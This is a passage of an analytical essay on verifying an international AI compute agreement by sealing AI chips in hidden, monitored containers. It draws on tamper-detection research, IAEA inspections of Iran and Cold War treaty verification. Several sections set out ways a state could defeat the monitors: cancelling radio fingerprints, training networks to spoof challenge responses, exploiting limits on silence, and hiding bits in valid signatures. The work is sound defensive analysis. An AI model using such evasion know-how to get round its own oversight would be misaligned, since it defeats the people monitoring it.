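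Another objection is that this means trusting a few large companies. When a reader of the Ritual employee's essay asked whether its message was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the author replied that these companies do solve one problem, physical custody of the hardware, but conceded that governments can still compel them to cooperate. According to the essay, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. An agreement between the United States and China could hardly rely on a certificate from an American cloud company, whatever its reputation.

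### When the holder is the suspect

Cloud customers compensate for attestation's weakness to physical access by finding out who holds the machine and where it is. This doesn't work in the container scheme, because the holder is the party under suspicion and the machine's location is secret.

Proof of Cloud treats the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues argue that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. State A is not disinterested, because a few months of undetected training might give it a military advantage, and its main risk would be B finding out. A certificate in which A vouches for its own custody would therefore add nothing to A's promise to keep the rules.

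The location might be easier to keep secret. TPM certificates often reveal a cloud region, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A machine could prove that its certificate belongs to one of several approved providers without revealing which. Similarly, A could prove that its container was at one of 50 approved sites. But B would have to approve the sites first, so it would learn all 50 possible locations. Someone other than A would also have to guard each site. A neutral state could provide the guards, but they would then know where the container was.

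### An enclosure in place of a site

The best answer to this problem is that B needs protection against physical access, and a guarded building is only one way to provide it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues themselves suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for hardware on a customer's own premises, using attestation together with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. They compare this with Apple's program for protecting the hardware behind its private AI cloud. They mention this only briefly and do not consider an owner with the resources of a state.

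DCEA could be adapted to the container. The two states would take over the cloud provider's role by installing a security chip in the enclosure and certifying it together in the inspection hall. Each CPU's report would include a hash of a key tied to that chip, so the evidence would link the CPU to the container instead of to a building. B would then know that the CPU was in the container without learning where the container was. But DCEA's proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, an assumption that the data center's guards support in the original design. The proof would apply to the container only if the enclosure prevented tampering.

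That requirement is demanding because the people around the container would work for A, so B could not rely on guards to stop an intruder. The enclosure itself has to reveal an intrusion to B or destroy its keys before A can reach them. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes, so weekly inspections would be far too infrequent. If A extracted a key and closed the container again without leaving a trace, B would have no reason to doubt any later report.

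The alarm must also be independent of the keys it protects. If a CPU signed the messages reporting that the enclosure was intact, anyone who had extracted its key could keep sending them after cutting the enclosure open. A separate device with its own key would have to monitor the enclosure, and A must not be able to reach that key without setting off the alarm.

Protection must start before the container leaves the inspection hall. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during shipping or setup as one way an attacker could plant their device, so the joint inspection has to cover the memory modules and circuit boards as well as the AI chips.

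Walls alone would not be enough, because attacks like Mior work through software. A must be able to load its models and send queries but must not control the software underneath the virtual machines. Both states would need to approve that software and every security update to it, and the container would need a way to install updates without being opened.

Finally, the enclosure has to withstand a much stronger attacker than the researchers in these studies, who built their devices on small budgets and published their results. A could buy the same servers, build identical containers and practice on them for years before touching the sealed one.

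## Sealing the hardware and showing that it has stayed sealed

An enclosure can protect hardware in three ways. Tamper resistance makes breaking in slower and more expensive, as the walls of a bank safe do. Tamper evidence means that a break-in leaves a sign someone can find later, such as a torn seal. Tamper response means that sensors detect the intruder during the break-in and trigger an automatic reaction, usually erasing secret keys.

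A tamper response lets state B notice a break-in from a distance. If the monitoring device in the container erases its signing key when its sensors detect a drill, B notices that the signed messages have stopped. Tamper resistance alone isn't enough, because state A has the container and plenty of time to break in. An ordinary seal doesn't help much while the container is away, because B can't inspect it.

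The response to tampering could also destroy the AI chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe capacitors that apply an excessive voltage to a chip and a coating of nanothermite, which releases intense heat when ignited. They think destroying the chips is necessary only if the enclosure has to prevent future misuse. For verification, it is enough that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. A military would probably refuse the destructive version, since a false alarm could destroy its computers in the middle of a war. Erasing only the monitor's key would leave A's chips working, but A could no longer prove compliance.

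The erasure has to be faster than the attack. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, explains that the "football", the command device that accompanies the US president, is thick because of a fear of shaped charges. These explosives can produce a plasma jet that travels at 8,000 meters per second and would cross 10 centimeters in about 13 microseconds, so the alarm circuit must erase the codes in that time. In tests of another control device, 1-millimeter chip fragments survived the self-destruct charge, so programmers split all the key material into two parts and stored them more than a millimeter apart.

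The best commercial enclosures protect objects much smaller than a rack of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device. For enclosures that destroy a single chip when broken, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a feasibility rating of "medium" and a timescale of one to five years.

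### Inspecting the contents together

Premise 1 requires that, when the parties sealed the enclosure, it held what A had declared. Harack and colleagues think states can check this with methods from nuclear arms control, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans, verify the equipment and watch the entrances. For the container, the two teams would measure the walls and floor to find hidden spaces, match every board and cable to A's declaration, and remove anything undeclared.

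Neither team can be alone with the hardware during this process, even briefly, because someone would need only minutes to install a device like the one used in the DDRop attack.

Harack and colleagues describe one way for the states to test hardware separately. A random number generator based on radioactive decay could determine whose turn it is, and the testing would have no fixed end. A party that altered the hardware would then risk the other side testing it next. This works only if the tests are quick and cheap and would reveal the alteration. Tests on a container full of leading-edge chips are unlikely to meet those conditions.

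The states also have to agree on the monitoring equipment. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* describes the same problem in warhead inspections, where both sides have to trust the measuring device. The host must be confident that the device has no hidden channel for leaking secrets, and the inspector needs to know that its results are genuine.

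### Seismic stations in concrete

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States worked on this problem during the Cold War. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, each side wanted seismic sensors at the other's test sites. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's cryptography work, calls the two sides the host and the monitor and assumes that both are deceitful.

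According to Anderson's chapter, the design protected the sensors by fitting them into a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and filling the hole with concrete. The assembly was so solid that the seismometers themselves would very probably register any attempt to tamper with them. Random challenge inspections gave further protection.

The station would send about 100 million bits of data a day. It would sign them with RSA, a digital signature scheme, partly because there was no third party that both sides trusted. But a signature would not settle a dispute if people had access to the key. After an incriminating message, one side could claim that the official responsible for the key had defected and forged the message. The station would therefore generate its keys internally, after both sides had sealed it.

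Whichever side built the station could also have given it hidden functions. Several proposed protocols dealt with this through "cut and choose," in which one side builds several identical devices and the other picks some to dismantle.

Both ideas would help with the container. If its monitoring device creates a signing key after the doors close, nobody at the factory can have kept a copy. The random number generator must not be rigged, however, because a builder who can predict its output can compute the key. Cut and choose makes it risky for the builder to rig the generator. Suppose A builds 100 monitoring devices, and B chooses one at random to install and dismantles the other 99. If A has rigged a single device, B has a 1 percent chance of installing it. The states could not do this with the AI chips, because they need to keep most of them.

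Cut and choose can protect either side. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, the host builds the radiation detectors, and the inspector decides which ones to use and may take the rest home for testing. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector builds the detectors, and the host may destroy a random sample. The second arrangement would suit A if A feared that B's monitor contained a transmitter.

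The seismic stations were easier to protect in other ways. The monitor knew where they were and could send inspectors without warning. A seismometer also works well in concrete, whereas AI chips need cooling. Current chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, so 144 of them could produce about 170 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne suggest a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they propose putting metal-coated foam in the vents. The foam would block any straight path inside, and radio sensors could monitor its exact shape.

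### Walls that produce the key

If a monitoring device stores its key in memory, a skilled attacker may find a way to read it without triggering the alarm. A physically unclonable function avoids storing the key by deriving it from accidental physical differences, which can be in the enclosure instead of in a chip. A mesh of fine conductors runs through the enclosure wall, and a circuit inside measures the mesh's electrical properties and computes the key from them. Drilling through the wall damages the mesh and changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer reproduce the key.

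The wall therefore protects the key even when the power is off, whereas a system that relies on active sensors needs a battery. But Petrie and Aarne point out that computing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They recommend adding active sensors, which can respond within milliseconds. While the circuit is using the key, an attacker may also be able to read it from the wiring with fine probes or a laser. The enclosure therefore has to prevent an attacker from reaching that wiring without first destroying the mesh.

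Researchers have built covers of this kind for circuit boards. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) consider them promising but hard to extend to a whole system.

### The radio fingerprint of a closed space

Staat and colleagues developed a method for larger enclosures. One antenna inside a metal case sends a radio signal, which bounces off everything in the case before it reaches a second antenna. The received signal serves as a fingerprint of the interior. The system records a reference while the case is known to be intact and raises an alarm if a later measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold.

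They tested this on a working Dell server by drilling a grid of holes in its lid and using a robot to insert a 1-millimeter-thick needle to a depth of 40 millimeters. Over the ten-day experiment, the server's processors switched between idle and full load about every three hours. Before it began, the researchers took 300 measurements of the untouched server and excluded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, laboratory equipment detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

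These figures leave out about 50 other usable holes, nearly all in a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly. The method is also less sensitive near the walls. Staat and colleagues add that an attacker could use a plastic needle to carry a very thin wire, which might be harder to detect. Their system would treat any loss of power as a break-in, since someone might have altered it while it was off.

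Moving parts make false alarms more likely. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested radio tamper detection on a desktop computer using a narrow band of frequencies. When they set the alarm threshold with the fan off and then turned the fan on, 83 percent of measurements of the untouched computer caused an alarm. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of needle insertions. The researchers then used a panel of 64 small, electronically switched reflectors and found a setting that reduced the fan's influence. With that setting, the system missed 23 percent of insertions and raised no false alarms.

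A container would be harder still, because it has to travel. None of these experiments tested a computer that had travelled a long distance since its reference measurement. If a rack shifted slightly on the road, the fingerprint might no longer match, and B could not tell whether the journey or a break-in was the cause. Taking a new reference after the journey would not help, since A could have altered the contents by then.

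### Cameras, accelerometers and other sensors

Harack and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of ordinary sensors, such as video and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers, which measure movement and vibration. These could reveal a break-in without revealing what the chips are computing. Each also reacts to harmless events:

| Sensor | What a break-in might change | What else could cause the reading |
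|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light or movement inside | A failing lamp or loose cable |
| Accelerometer or microphone | Vibration from drilling or cutting | Traffic, generators, moving the container |
| Temperature sensor | Airflow through a new opening | Weather or a change in workload |
| Power meter | A chip removed or a device added | A failed chip or a change in workload |

Some readings need to be coarse to protect A's secrets. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can expose its data even when confidential computing is on. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same risk.

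In an ordinary data center, inspectors can supplement the sensors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers monitoring sufficient if inspectors initially have ongoing physical access to the chips, alongside tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If doubts remain, the facility can be shut down completely. B would have no inspectors at the hidden container and no independent way to cut its power.

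### When the owner simulates the interior

A might feed the sensors false inputs without tampering with them or their keys. It could place a screen in front of the camera and shake the accelerometer with recorded vibrations. The signatures would be valid, but the readings would no longer match the actual interior.

To prevent this, B needs a challenge whose physical result A cannot compute in time. A simple random challenge, such as ordering a lamp inside the container to flash in an unpredictable pattern, would expose an old recording, but A could write a program that added the right flashes to the picture.

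Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, built such a system in a steel container 6 meters long. They filled it with empty steel drums and installed two antennas and 20 small aluminum mirrors on motors. Each mirror could turn to 200 positions, and every combination changed the path of the radio waves through the room. The method works as follows:

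1. The Verifier installs the equipment, and the parties seal the room.
2. The Verifier chooses random combinations of mirror positions, records the radio response to each, and keeps the list secret.
3. Later, from a distance, the Verifier sends one of these combinations. The mirrors turn, and the Prover has to return the new response within a short time.
4. The Verifier compares the response with the recorded one and deletes that combination from the list.

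The Verifier can send other random combinations in between. It cannot check those responses, but the Prover does not know which ones matter.

Over four weeks, the response to a given mirror combination stayed nearly the same, and different combinations gave clearly different responses. Moving one drum by about a millimeter detectably changed the response. The researchers estimated that the mirrors had at least 10<sup>18</sup> distinguishable combinations, far too many to record in advance. A full simulation of the radio waves would involve about a trillion unknowns, roughly a thousand times more than the largest simulations at the time.

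Machine learning is a more realistic attack, because it needs only examples. Tobisch and colleagues trained neural networks on up to 1.28 million combinations and their responses. The networks could not deceive the Verifier when 16 or more mirrors were active. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that defeating 20 mirrors would take about 11 million examples, or eight weeks of continuous measurement.

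That margin is too small for a container that stays away for months. At 0.4 seconds per measurement, A could collect nearly 80 million examples in a year. B could make the equipment slower or add mirrors, since the number of examples needed rises steeply with each mirror. However, the estimate is based on the neural networks of 2023 and assumes that better ones would not change how the difficulty grows.

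Shaygan Tabar and colleagues studied an attacker who tries to hide a break-in from the radio system as it happens. They assumed the attacker had copied or simulated the interior and knew exactly how a needle would change the signal. If the original signal is *H* and the needle changes it by *D*, the attacker sends an extra signal of −*D*, so the receiver still measures *H* + *D* − *D* = *H*. In simulations with a reflector setting the attacker knew, this hid much of the needle's effect. With random settings the attacker did not know, the attack could at best cancel the average effect. At the most favorable frequencies, the system then missed fewer than 10 percent of insertions.

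The defense with reflectors depends on keeping their settings secret, so if the settings are inside the container, A has another secret to steal. In the experiment with mirrors, B keeps the secret list at home, and the method needs no tamper-resistant sensors in the room. It could therefore reveal a break-in even if A had copied every signing key in the container.

But B has to make that list without A seeing it, in a hall full of A's engineers. A has to be sure that B's instrument is not also recording information about A's computers. Both sides also have to believe that A cannot build an exact copy of the room. Tobisch and colleagues suggest making the room harder to copy by having the inspector bring in objects with complicated random shapes, such as balls of crumpled aluminum foil, just before it is sealed. No one has yet tested the method with running servers, whose fans and cables could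 move farther than the drums, which moved a millimeter.

### Do parallel sensors make cheating much harder?

If each monitoring stream has its own root of trust, as Harack and colleagues propose, A would have to cancel the radio signal, keep the accelerometers still and preserve the mesh in the walls at the same time. A could practice on copies, but one mistake on the real container could reveal the tampering.

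This is a good argument if the streams fail for different reasons. If one company made all the streams' security chips, a single stolen list of keys could compromise every stream. A shared battery, clock or communications device could have the same effect. The sensors might also share a blind spot, such as a section of floor that neither the cameras nor the radio waves reach. An accurate enough copy of the container would help A deceive several sensors at once.

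People make the same mistake with human checks. Five inspectors who each miss one error in ten would all miss the same error only once in 100,000 times if their failures were independent, but they often aren't. Anderson describes how in 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a plane and lost track of them for 36 hours. Five separate checks should have caught the error, but some crew members skipped theirs, the navigator looked only at the wing without the live missiles, and the airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist.

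The states therefore have to design for independence. For network monitoring, Harack and colleagues suggest that A, B and a credible third party could each supply a system that records the same traffic, with an automatic alert if the records differ. The states could do the same with sensors. They could also choose sensors that rely on different physical effects and give each one its own power supply.

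More sensors would also produce more false alarms. If ten sensors each gave one false alarm a year, the container might have to return for inspection almost every month. B could choose to ignore an alarm unless a second sensor also went off, but then A could set off one sensor without consequences.

### Repairs behind the seal

Harack and colleagues warn that losing contact with an AI chip is not reliable evidence of tampering, because the chips fail so often. A could remove a chip and report it as broken, so the other sensors would have to show that the chip was still in place and no longer drawing power.

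If 5 percent of the chips failed each year, the container would lose about seven of its 144. Petrie and Aarne expect spare chips to cover such losses more easily in systems like NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches. In a grid such as Google's, the chips pass data through their neighbors, so one failed chip disrupts the routes other chips use. The monitoring equipment needs spares too, because a dead battery or broken sensor could look like an attack.

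Someone will eventually have to open the container for repairs. Nuclear weapons have the same problem. Technicians need a separate unlock code to turn off the tamper protection before maintenance, and the devices that store those codes need similar protection. For the container, each state could hold half of the code, so that neither could open it alone without triggering the tamper response. After the repair, the states would have to repeat the joint inspection, create new keys and record a new fingerprint. Radio monitoring has an advantage here because the states can reset it after opening the container, whereas they cannot open and reseal a security mesh.

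The states could also seal each rack separately inside the container. A failed rack could then go back to the inspection hall while the other stayed sealed and kept working. But to remove the rack, A would have to open the outer container at its hidden location without B's inspectors present. During that time, the inner enclosure would be the only barrier between A's engineers and the remaining 72 chips.

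## Unbroken contact and what happens when it is lost

Premise 3 requires that nobody has altered the enclosure since the inspection. Tamper sensors may detect an intruder, but their alarm reaches B only through network equipment that A runs. A could cut the connection, open the container and then restore the connection. B therefore has to treat silence as a possible break-in, and the two states have to agree on how much silence to allow. Harack and colleagues ask for "sufficiently continuous" contact, but warn that a nearly continuous flow of information gives attackers more ways in.

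### One liveness ping

Suppose B sends each container a liveness ping every five seconds and accepts answers for two seconds. One exchange works as follows:

1. B generates a new 256-bit random number, notes the time and sends the number to a network address that A has provided.
2. A's network equipment passes the number on to the monitoring device in the container.
3. The device signs the number together with a counter and the current state of the tamper sensors, and sends back the result.
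4. B checks the signature with the public key it recorded in the inspection hall. It also checks that the counter has gone up by one and that the answer arrived in time.

A container would answer about 6.3 million of these pings a year. As with any signed challenge, each answer shows only that someone or something able to use the key was reachable at that moment.

Pings can preserve the trust that the inspection established, but they can't add to it. Suppose B leaves the inspection hall thinking there is a 5 percent chance that A has a copy of the key. Perfect answers are equally likely whether or not A has a copy, so after a year of them the chance is still 5 percent.

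They don't preserve it perfectly either. If A has a 1 percent chance each month of breaking in unnoticed, B's doubt grows from 5 percent to about 25 percent over two years. To reduce that doubt, the states would have to bring the container back, inspect it and create new keys.

### How long may a container stay silent?

Pings help against attacks that have to take the device offline, for example by cutting its power or freezing its circuits before the device can erase its key. The limit on silence determines how long A has to carry out such an attack. Pings add nothing against an attacker who can fool the sensors while the device keeps answering. If the tamper response always worked, the length of a silence would hardly matter, because a container that came back after a week with the same key could not have been opened.

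The longest allowed loss of contact must therefore be shorter than the time A needs to open the enclosure, alter the contents and close it again. Suppose these steps take 40, 10 and 60 minutes, or 110 in total. If A's aim is to steal the signing key, the limit would have to be under 50 minutes, because once A has the key it can restore contact from a computer outside the enclosure and close the enclosure afterwards.

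Nobody can know these times precisely. If B's own engineers need 50 minutes to break into a test container, B learns that the fastest attack takes 50 minutes or less, but not how much less. A can also keep its best method secret. Some published hardware attacks take only minutes on an unsealed server, so with a one-hour limit the walls would have to provide most of the delay.

A could also spread the work over several silences, each just under the limit, so the agreement would need a second limit on the total silence in a month.

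A short limit is safer but causes more false alarms. Suppose A has 200 containers, and each loses contact for more than a minute once per 1,000 hours for innocent reasons. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a one-minute limit would cause 200 × 8,760 / 1,000 ≈ 1,750 recalls a year. If each container loses contact for more than an hour only once in five years, a one-hour limit would cause 200 / 5 = 40 recalls a year.

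If every recall took a week, a container under the one-minute limit would work for about six weeks and then spend a week away. About 29 of the 200 containers would be out of service at any time, and recalls would fall to about 1,500 a year, because containers in the inspection hall can't lose contact in the field. Under the one-hour limit, fewer than one container would be away on average. A military could accept that, but the longer limit would give an attacker 60 times as much time.

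Backup connections could ease this conflict. Suppose each container has two links, each of which fails once per 1,000 hours for an average of ten minutes. If the failures are independent, both links will be down at the same time about once in 3 million hours of operation. For the whole fleet, that is roughly one recall every two years, even with a one-minute limit. But a storm, a power cut or a fault in A's network equipment could disable both links at once. A second link could also reveal more about where the container is.

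### Records that bridge a gap

The monitoring device could keep recording while the connection is down and send B its records afterwards. Each record would include a hash of the one before, so A couldn't remove or change a record in the middle without breaking the chain.

Someone who steals the key could still sign a false history of the gap. The states can reduce this danger with forward-secure signatures, in which the device regularly replaces its private key with a new one computed from the old, then erases the old one. The public key stays the same. If the device does this every minute, someone who steals the key at 12:30 can forge every record from then on, but not a record for 12:20.

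The records are also useful only if the device had power, enough memory and a reliable clock throughout the gap, and if its sensors measured the real interior. A could destroy an incriminating record and blame an empty battery. The agreement would therefore have to count any time missing from the records as part of the gap.

B also needs A to hand over the records. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reports that cameras had recorded footage of Iranian nuclear sites, but inspectors could not see it. Iran had said it would turn the footage over if the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal.

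### Continuity of knowledge in nuclear inspections

The cameras belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't watch every fuel store all the time, so they measure the material once and then use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched it since. This unbroken record is called continuity of knowledge. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* compares it to a chain that is lost once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras.

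In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and monitored 165 facilities remotely, using unattended equipment that sends readings to its offices. This remote monitoring is the closest existing practice to the container's data streams. In its report for the year to June 2025, the IAEA says such equipment played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors had trouble reaching a site, particularly in Ukraine.

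The same report gives the availability of the IAEA's cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors as more than 99.9 percent. This figure is based on failures per use of a system, so it doesn't show how long the interruptions lasted. The IAEA attributes the high availability to redundant, modular equipment and preventive maintenance. Redundancy would work in a container too, but technicians couldn't visit to maintain the equipment.

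The IAEA also has experience in deciding how long a gap can safely be. Its cameras take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. The IAEA Bulletin (2016) explains that the intervals are longer in storage areas, where anyone moving the material would need to install a crane. The limit on silence follows the same reasoning, which is easier to apply to a heavy cask of spent fuel because the IAEA has a good idea of how long it takes to set up a crane. B would have to guess how quickly A's best engineers could steal a key.

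### What the IAEA lost in Iran

Iran weakened the monitoring of its nuclear program in several steps. In February 2021 it ended the IAEA's access to the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later told its board that Iran was not responding to requests for access to the monitoring equipment. Crisis Group quotes him as saying that the agency's confidence in its ability to maintain continuity of knowledge "had recently significantly further declined".

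In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges Iran chose to show them, but they had no record of how many it had made in the meantime.

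Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The agency estimated that Iran had held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile, or on how many centrifuges Iran had.

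The gap was still open in November 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should normally verify such highly enriched material every month, but they had not done so since June 2025. The IAEA also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared shortly before the bombing, or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the attacks began.

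Iran withheld the footage, removed the cameras and refused access, and the bombing interrupted the inspections. Equipment failure played little part, so more reliable cameras would not have changed that. Likewise, a container with perfectly reliable radios would stop transmitting if A switched them off.

Unlike the IAEA, B wouldn't know where to point a satellite after losing contact. The agency knew which tunnels at Isfahan had held highly enriched uranium, and after losing access it could still see regular vehicle traffic at the entrance in commercial satellite images. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, argues that the IAEA's system works because it compares information from many overlapping sources. The container's streams might use different sensors and keys, but A could cut them all off at once.

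If the container came back, B would have an advantage, because the two states could inspect it again and start a new record. But the inspectors might never learn what the chips had done while contact was lost, because a computation leaves the chips looking the same. Uranium that Iran has hidden, by contrast, still exists, and inspectors might find it later.

### Going silent in a crisis

Armed forces often stop transmitting when they fear attack, because an enemy can use radio signals to find them. In a crisis, A might therefore silence its containers for purely defensive reasons, or it might do so to break the agreement while B is busy. Because innocent silences become more common in a crisis, B can infer less about A's intentions from a silence at the time it most wants to know them.

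If many containers go silent at once, A could combine their chips for a large computation. Gloria Z estimates that 100 GPUs would need about 100 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the 144 chips in one container would need about 70 days. They could do very little of that work in an hour offline, so the main danger with a single container is tampering. But at the same rate, the 28,800 chips in 200 containers could reach that threshold in a little over eight hours if A could link them efficiently. Linking containers scattered across a country would be hard, but A could gather them in one hall once they were silent. The agreement might therefore limit both how many containers may be silent at once and how long each may stay silent.

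A third state could cause a silence by jamming the connection. If each silence led to a recall, the jammer could force A to bring its computers out of hiding and transport them to a known inspection hall. B could do the same, or simply claim that A's answers had never arrived. The states could settle disputes over missing answers by routing the messages through servers in a neutral country, which would record whether each answer had reached them. These records could not show who had jammed the link on A's side.

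A might not obey a recall in a crisis, because it would have to send military computers, possibly many of them, to a hall whose location B knows. If inspectors there could check ten containers a week, clearing a fleet of 200 would take 20 weeks. A would lose much of its mobile computing power while it feared an attack.

Iran's conduct suggests that a state under threat would refuse. In February 2026 Iran wrote to the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, but promised to resume its obligations once conditions allowed. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learned confidential. A would have similar fears about the inspection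 hall.

Iran is an imperfect comparison because it had already been bombed and had no equivalent of the container scheme's promise to keep the location secret. A might also expect B to recall its own containers in return. Still, the IAEA maintained that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, and this did not get the inspectors back in.

### Should silence count as a violation?

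There is a good case for treating any silence beyond the limit as a violation. A runs the connection and is in the best position to keep it working, and a strict rule would give A a reason to pay for backup links and spare batteries. If B had to prove that A had tampered with the container, A could hide the evidence by staying silent. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for not requiring such proof. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran's failures to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its inspection agreement.

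The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* could lead to the same result in a different way. It prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If a long silence meant that a container with 144 chips no longer counted as monitored, it would be far over that limit. The draft also gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first, so they would still have another source of information if a data link were lost.

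But a strict rule would punish A for many things it could not control. With a one-minute limit, the fleet in the example would commit nearly five violations a day without anyone cheating. B would soon learn to ignore them, which would help A if it later cheated. A jammer could also put an innocent state in breach. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA made a related argument in PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), saying that to blame Iran for the interruption of monitoring was to blame the victim of the attacks. By contrast, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle had kept the inspectors out.

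A formal finding of a violation can also make a dangerous situation worse. Israel began its attack the day after the board's finding against Iran. The finding may not have caused the attack, but a state considering the container scheme would notice the timing and might fear that a rival could use a broken antenna as a pretext for an attack.

The agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by separating what B knows from whether A is to blame. The IAEA already does this. In January 2026 it told Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no uranium had been diverted, which is different from accusing Iran of diverting it. Similarly, a container that exceeded the limit could automatically lose its verified status, whatever the cause. A would then have a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to bring it in, and would violate the agreement only if it missed this deadline.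 The states could agree on an extension if a neutral body confirmed that A was under attack.

This rule is fairer than punishing every silence, and it lets A recover from an honest failure. But it would also give A up to two weeks, and longer in a war, with a container that B could not monitor. B would have to assume that A could use all 144 chips as it liked during that time. If A then ignored the deadline, B could declare a violation, impose sanctions or leave the agreement, but it could not send anyone to collect the container.

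## Keeping the location secret while the data flow

Premise 5 requires that the data streams not reveal the container's location. State A has to be convinced of this before the container leaves the inspection hall. If state B finds the container, A can move it, but whatever revealed the first location would probably reveal the next one too.

Equipment that B helped to build might secretly send out the location in messages that look normal. Even if the equipment doesn't do this, B might work out the location from the timing of the messages or from the sensor readings in them.

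### One bit from each missile silo

In the late 1970s the United States considered a similar bargain for its nuclear missiles. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, giant trucks would have moved 100 Minuteman missiles at random around a field of 1,000 silos. An observer could not have told whether a truck was carrying a missile, so the Soviet Union would have had to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying all 100 missiles. But the Soviet Union also needed to know that there were no more than 100 missiles.

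The proposed solution was a sealed Soviet sensor package in every silo:

1. The sensor detects whether the silo contains a missile. The result is a single bit, 1 or 0.
2. The sensor signs this bit with a key that the United States does not have, so the United States cannot forge the answer.
3. The signed message goes to an American monitoring facility, which forwards it to Moscow.
4. The Soviet Union counts the silos that report a missile.

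The plan was safe for the United States only if the sensor's answer revealed nothing beyond that one bit. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts the discovery that the signature could contain a hidden message. Ten bits can represent 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 numbers, enough to identify any silo in the field. If a sensor had a record of which silo it was in, it could have added that silo's number to its answer, and the Soviet Union would have known which 100 silos to attack.

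Some details of this story are uncertain, though the mathematics does not depend on them. Simmons published the account 20 years later, and a well-documented American plan from the same period looks different. *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019) describes how the Carter administration adopted a plan to shuffle 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Soviet satellites would have checked for missiles through viewing ports in the shelter roofs, because the Americans assumed the Soviet Union would never agree to on-site inspections. The ports made the shelters more expensive and possibly weaker, and the Reagan administration cancelled the plan. The Minuteman scheme may have been a separate proposal, and it never went into service either. Simmons also writes that the earliest hidden channels held only a couple of bits, so a sensor might have needed several messages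 to identify its silo.

### Hidden bits in a valid signature

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains what he called a subliminal channel with a device that has two secret keys. A message prepared with either key passes the same public check, so the American facility would see a correct message both times. Moscow, which also has the keys, could read one message as 0 and the other as 1.

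Many signature schemes allow far more than two valid signatures for the same message, because signing starts with a random number. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the device chooses a random number *k* and computes

*r* = (*g*<sup>*k*</sup> mod *p*) mod *q*,

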